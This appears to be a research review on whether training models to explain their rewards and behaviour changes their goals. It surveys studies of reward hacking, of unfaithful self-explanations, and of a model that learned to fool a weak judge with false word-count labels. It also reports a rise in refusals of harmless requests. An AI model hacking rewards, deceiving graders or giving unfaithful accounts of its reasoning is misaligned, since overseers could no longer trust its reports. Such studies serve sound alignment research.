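*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first test. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with this motive, and then on 200 examples of PRISM-4 reasoning about its score and deciding to hack. During reinforcement learning, each coding problem had one faulty test case, so only a hack could earn the reward. The prompts in training said that the model's desire for score was unsatisfied, and those in the final test said that it was satisfied. The table compares how often differently trained copies of the model still hacked in that test.

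| Training | Hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Documents and examples | About 10% |
| Documents without examples | About 100% |
| General instruction to hack | About 50% |
| Instruction to hard-code the expected answers | About 0% |

The last two rows are inoculation prompts, used without any preparatory training. The most specific prompt worked best, but developers who can describe a hack in that much detail could often detect and penalize it instead.

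The 10% figure doesn't establish that the model acquired the intended motive. Commenters on *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* pointed out that the model might have learned to hack when the prompt contained one phrase and not when it contained another. They suggested changing only a few words between the training and test prompts, and giving a model the 200 examples without the documents. The researchers also report that their model hacked simple problems whose tests were all correct, which a model that wanted only the score would have had no need to do, because an honest solution would have earned full marks. The examples only showed PRISM-4 hacking when unsatisfied, and the model appears to have learned that pattern instead of the motive behind it.

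### Honest people can give wrong reasons

In inoculation, developers choose the explanation deliberately. Annotators usually try to explain their preferences accurately, but people often don't know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist.

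Wu tested whether something similar happens when people compare AI answers. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

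The experiment creates an error that wouldn't normally occur in annotation, but it shows that a fluent, relevant reason is weak evidence of what led to the choice. Explanations written after a swap were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write, so a developer could not have filtered them out using either measure.

Language models that judge answers have a similar weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always noticed the error when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When only their choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%.

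### What wrong reasons teach

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, measured the effect of training on bad reasons. They trained a language model on pairs of answers, using the usual preference loss plus an auxiliary loss for explaining why the preferred answer was better. Lampinen and colleagues had similarly added an explanation loss to the reinforcement learning loss. A language model wrote the rationales after being told which answer was preferred, so they were guesses at the reasons for the original preferences.

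With useful rationales, the model needed about 3,000 training pairs to reach a level that took about 9,000 without them. The researchers then kept the preferences correct but made the rationales wrong. When they paired each rationale with a different question, the model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10% and lost 87%.

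Correct preferences clearly did not protect the model from wrong reasons. But every rationale was wrong, which is much worse than a careful annotator's occasional mistakes. The opponent had also trained on good rationales, so the figures don't show how much worse wrong reasons are than none. Reversed rationales caused a smaller loss than shuffled ones, perhaps because they still mentioned relevant qualities, such as clarity, while shuffled ones were about something else entirely.

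The stated reasons affected more than the win rate. On one dataset, where the rationales often mentioned conciseness, the model's answers were less than a fifth as long as those of a model trained on preferences alone. This is welcome if people really preferred the short answers for their brevity, but the same training would teach the wrong goal just as effectively if they had preferred those answers for being correct.

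Some errors in training data do less harm than others. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on about 22,000 pieces of reasoning that reached the right answer with models fine-tuned on about 26,000 that reached a wrong one. The two groups improved almost equally in mathematics, science and coding. Reasoning that reaches a wrong answer can still teach useful habits, such as working through a problem step by step. A false explanation of a reward may be more harmful because its main purpose is to identify the goal, and the model's test scores may improve even when the explanation gets the goal wrong.

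### Checking the reasons

Developers can leave out reasons that don't help. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied passages that people had marked as the evidence for an answer. Reading only these passages raised a model's accuracy on one reading task from 68% to 74%, but the model would have got about a quarter of the questions it still got wrong right if it had read the whole text. Leaving out relevant words did more damage than adding irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore trained only on passages that led the model to the right answer. Together with other changes, this improved accuracy by 3% on that task and by 0.4% on another.

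Discarding doubtful reasons need not cost much, since ReCouPLe still worked when only a quarter of its comparisons had one. Researchers have proposed several other ways to find or prevent bad reasons:

- *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) gives a judge's reasons to a weaker judge and measures whether they improve its verdicts. That paper also found that as training made a judge more accurate, its reasons became less consistent with its verdicts.
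- *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) scores reasons separately from answers, and gives a low score to an unconvincing one even if it reaches the right answer.
- Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, look for annotators who contradict themselves. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.
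- Wu suggests having annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose, so that they can't invent them afterwards.

When training is confounded, most of these checks would miss a false reason that fits the rewards as well as the true one. "It reached the end of the level" predicts every CoinRun reward in training and would help a weaker judge predict them too. An annotator could repeat it with perfect consistency, and Carton and colleagues' filter would keep it. Developers would have to compare the reason with the intended goal directly, for example by asking the designers what reward an agent should get if it reached the wall without the coin. The designers can answer without building the level, and a reason that implies ten points would fail the check.

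## Does a model that states the intended reason act on it?

A true reason can still fail to change what a model does. A model could learn what its designers wanted, say so when asked, and go on pursuing a proxy goal, or pursue reward for its own sake. This is the strongest objection to explaining rewards, and it depends on keeping three claims apart:

- The model knows the intended goal, meaning that its internal features contain the information.
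- The model reports the intended goal when someone asks.
- The model's behaviour depends on the intended goal, so a CoinRun agent changes its route when the coin moves.

A CoinRun agent could know and report the goal without acting on it. Take the version with randomly coloured coins, in which the agent has to track the coin to explain its reward correctly, but suppose it had already learned to run right before explanation training began. As in the simplified calculation for the odd-one-out task, its policy head gives each option a score of

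$$w_{\text{wall}}\,a+w_{\text{coin}}\,b$$

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the wall and coin signals. Early in training the network has no coin feature, so *b* is 0 and $w_{\text{coin}}$ stays at 0, while $w_{\text{wall}}$ grows until the agent reliably earns its reward. Explanation training then raises *b* to 6, but the coin still adds 0 × 6 = 0 to the score. The agent already earns full reward, so the rewards barely change $w_{\text{coin}}$. It can explain every reward correctly and still run past a coin that someone has moved.

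*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) makes the same point about decoders, which are networks trained to translate an agent's internal state into a readable form. A decoder's output shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a separate problem, in which fine-tuned models correctly identified which factors had influenced them but struggled to put those factors into words.

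A correct explanation of why behaviour was rewarded can be a false explanation of what caused it. A CoinRun agent that is running to the wall would be right to say that the designers gave points for the coin, but wrong to say that it is heading for the coin. A faithful explanation names the actual cause of the behaviour, so this agent would have to say that it is heading for the wall. That would warn the designers that training had gone wrong, but the agent would still miss the coin.

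### How often models name what influenced them

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints such as a suggested answer to a question, and the models almost never mentioned the ones that changed their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models trained to write out a chain of thought also often leave out what drove their answers.

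Hint tests cover only influences that researchers thought to plant, and they become less informative as models stop falling for the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

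$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

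But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

This is a small example of a deconfounded test. In the original dilemma, "don't intervene" and "spare the women" lead to the same choice, so the stated principle seems to explain it. In the swapped version they lead to different choices, and the model doesn't follow its stated principle. A single pair of answers can't establish what GPT-5.2 was following instead. Such failures also don't generally look like attempts to hide a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education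 and occupation, while sex and race had no special effect.

### Checking explanations by editing the prompt

The largest recent test of this kind looks for behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
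2. A second model flags an unexpected behaviour.
3. That model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the arguments were called *a* and *b*. The names misled it even though it traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

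The researchers then used about 37,000 of these results to train Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour, and about 40,000 to train Qwen3.5-397B. They trained separate copies to write explanations of their behaviour. They tested the models on a kind of hint that the training had not targeted. A user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model agreed. In half the cases the opinion had changed the model's answer, and in the other half it had made little or no difference. The table shows how often each model credited the opinion with affecting its answer.

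| Model and question | Before training: opinion mattered / didn't | After training: opinion mattered / didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, "Would your answer change without it?" | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, "Why did you answer that?" | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, "Would your answer change without it?" | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, "Why did you answer that?" | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |

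The small model learned to predict the effect of the opinion fairly well. The copy that learned to write explanations cited the opinion as a cause about equally often whether or not it had mattered, so it had learned to write admissions of influence but not to tell when they were true. The larger model's explanations were better, but they still cited the opinion in almost a third of the cases where it made no difference.

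Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, then trained both on data about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The apparent self-knowledge may therefore be a general ability to predict a certain kind of model, which another model could learn just as well.

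In another run, the researchers added a penalty for changes to Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions were no better than without the penalty. They recommend training with this penalty as a practical way to add self-explanation to a finished product. But the result also suggests that teaching a model to explain itself may not correct its goal, since the model can learn to do so with little change in its behaviour.

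The labels also take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to run each edited prompt to find out whether the edit changes the behaviour. For CoinRun, this would mean moving the coin and watching the agent. Designers who can do that can usually also reward the agent for reaching the moved coin, which addresses goal misgeneralization directly.

### Training that changes only the reports

Some methods are designed to train explanations without changing the behaviour being explained. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept one copy of Llama 3.1 8B frozen, so its behaviour could not change, and trained another copy to explain it. The trained copy learned to describe what kind of text activates an internal feature, how the output changes when researchers replace part of the internal activity, and which parts of a prompt affect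 the answer. On features not seen in training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B trained on the same task. This suggests that a model can use its own internals to explain itself, at least for this type of question.

OpenAI's confessions, introduced in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), also train the model's report on its own answer. After answering, the model writes a second text that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did it. A judge rewards this text only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the original answer, even if it admits to cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) why they expect this to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of fooling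 the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, honesty earns more if a lie also fools the judge half the time but the judge recognizes an honest admission more than half the time.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to deceive the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at noticing wrong answers as training went on. Over the same period, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misconduct but don't prevent it. Some of the improvement they found on other tests could come from more thorough checking of the answer, since longer and more careful reports would also mention more faults.

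Confessions would be of little use during confounded training. The CoinRun agent reaches the coin in every training level, so "fully complied" would be an honest report. After the coin moves, the agent could confess to missing it if it notices. In OpenAI's tests, models were more likely to give wrong confessions when confused about the task than when they had broken a rule on purpose, and a model with a misgeneralized goal may well be confused in this way.

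### Making the report part of the decision

In causal self-talk, the agent has to use its own statements. Roy and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained an identical-looking duck with a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent could read only by entering the room. The agent earned reward for collecting the duck with the requested tag. The tags usually stayed the same between trials, so the agent had to remember them. It also learned to output a message stating which room it believed each tag was in.

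Feeding this message back into the agent was not enough. Its memory already contained the same information, so it had no need to read the message. The researchers therefore replaced its current memory with its memory from the start of the episode, $m_0$, and kept the current message $z_t$:

$$m'_{t+1}=f\bigl([x_{t+1},z_t],\,m_0\bigr)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation and *f* is the network that updates the memory. With its memory gone, the agent had to rely on the message to find the right duck.

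To test the result, the researchers inserted false messages that gave a random room as the requested duck's location. Agents with an ordinary decoder ignored them, and agents that only received their own messages as input followed them slightly more often than chance. All three versions of causal self-talk made agents follow the false messages much more often, so the method did make the report one of the causes of behaviour. When the messages were sentences instead of lists of rooms, the version trained with reward worked best and one of the others hardly worked.

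The messages described where things were, though, not the agent's goal. A CoinRun version might have the agent output "the goal is the coin" and then act on that sentence without access to its memory. But the sentence would be the same in every level, and an agent that ignored it and ran to the right would still earn full reward. The message influenced the duck agent because the correct room varied. A stated goal would have the same influence only if the goal varied during training and the rewards depended on it.

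In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model's statements and behaviour to agree, and can choose which of the two to change. They asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request from that category. A panel of judge models scored whether the response fitted the stated rule.

When the researchers updated only the explanations, the model's rules became much better predictors of its behaviour. Gemini used the rules to write new requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. The normalized simulatability gain from reading the rules rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Updating only the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but the simulatability gain fell to −0.29 and refusals of harmless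 everyday requests rose from about 1% to 10%. Updating both gave results in between, with a gain of 0.66 and a 3.5% success rate for harmful requests.

A designer worried about goals would want the behaviour training version, because it rewards the model for doing what it says. Yet a comparison model whose responses were judged without any stated rule did slightly better on Gemini's requests. The method also has the usual weakness in confounded training. Pres and colleagues found that judges can't tell a vague rule from a precise one if the model complies with every request in the data.

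### Can a report pull behaviour along with it?

However, a network may use the same internal features to act and to explain, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents may have done. Training the network's explanations would then also change its behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence of such sharing in a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using labels collected from the model before training. A penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted a little, so some labels became wrong. When a label conflicted with the model's new behaviour, the model's explanation matched that behaviour in 79% of cases on multiple-choice questions, 82% on personal disputes and 63% on refusals.

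To look for a common cause of the answers and explanations, the researchers copied internal activity from one question to another at many places in the network and measured how much the answer and the explanation changed. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the trained one. The researchers also tested explanations of new behaviour. They taught a model to answer nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of the questions.

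In all these cases, the reports followed the behaviour. For reward explanations to help, they must influence behaviour, and Guo and colleagues' results are less encouraging about that. They replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's behaviour did not move towards Llama's. Its explanations became less accurate, but they still described Qwen's own behaviour better than Llama's. The penalty kept Qwen's behaviour from changing, so this was not a fair test of whether a new explanation can change behaviour. It does show that a model can train on explanations of different behaviour without changing its own.

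*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that training a model to describe its behaviour in one role also improved its self-reports in another. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its assistant in a separate "observer" role. They tested whether it could identify cases of sycophancy, lying and reward hacking, using a score in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The observer scored 0.907. When the assistant was asked directly, it scored 0.776 before this training and 0.892 afterwards, although the training targeted only the observer. The assistant's behaviour also shifted somewhat, despite measures to prevent this. The cause is unclear, but an outside model that read only the assistant's transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848. Most of the assistant's improvement therefore probably came from a better ability to report on itself,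 not from more visible misbehaviour.

The same study found that two larger outside models, trained on the observer's data, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer used information from inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. The studies used different models and questions, and the disagreement is unresolved.

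Training a model to explain the intended reason is most likely to change its behaviour through a shared feature if the model can't write the reason without that feature, and if the training begins while the policy is still forming. The odd-one-out agents met both conditions. The model is more likely to learn explaining as a separate skill when the words are predictable from the situation, when the policy already earns full reward, or when developers penalize changes in behaviour. Large language models can also develop a separate skill by applying to themselves their existing ability to write plausible explanations of people's conduct. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that explaining and answering are separable skills. Training on examples of explanations raised faithfulness scores for 13-billion-parameter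 models by 0.09 to 0.29, while training on correct answers often changed scores by less than 0.01 or made them worse.

### Telling shared features from a separate skill

The simplest check is a deconfounded test. Researchers move the coin, swap the men and women, or shuffle the answer options, then compare what the model does with what it said. This shows whether the model acts on its stated goal in those cases, but if the model doesn't, the test can't show why.

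To find out why, researchers can intervene on internal features, as Mini and colleagues did when they overwrote the channels that tracked the cheese. In CoinRun, they could overwrite the features that track the coin's position and colour with values from another level. Different combinations of effects on the agent's explanation and its route would suggest different internal structures.

| Explanation changes | Route changes | Likely structure |
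|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation and the policy both use the coin |
| Yes | No | The agent has a separate explaining skill |
| No | Yes | The policy uses the coin, but the explanation doesn't |
| No | No | Neither uses the coin, and both may depend on the wall |

The last row is a reason for caution about the correlation of 0.89. If an agent said "you touched the coin" whenever it neared the wall, it would use the same feature to speak and to act, so the effects on its explanation and behaviour would be highly correlated even though the shared feature was the proxy. Researchers therefore need to know which feature they are changing, as well as whether the explanation and the behaviour change together. Overwriting features can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so the results are more convincing if moving the actual coin has the same effect.

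Reading internal features without changing them gives weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, and asked it to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. It scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool, where 0.5 is chance. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the first as the cause of the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In a summary of the work, they advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive and confirming them with interventions where possible.

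A model that pursues reward itself needs a different test, because it would state the designers' reason whenever doing so scored well. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach two copies of a model the same reason for their rewards but opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. If each copy then did what it believed the grader preferred, their shared explanation would not be guiding their behaviour.

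All these comparisons become less informative once developers train against them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using an observer's reports to reward the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. To test whether explanations changed a model's goal, developers would need to keep some conflict cases, and some questions about the model's reasons, out of training.
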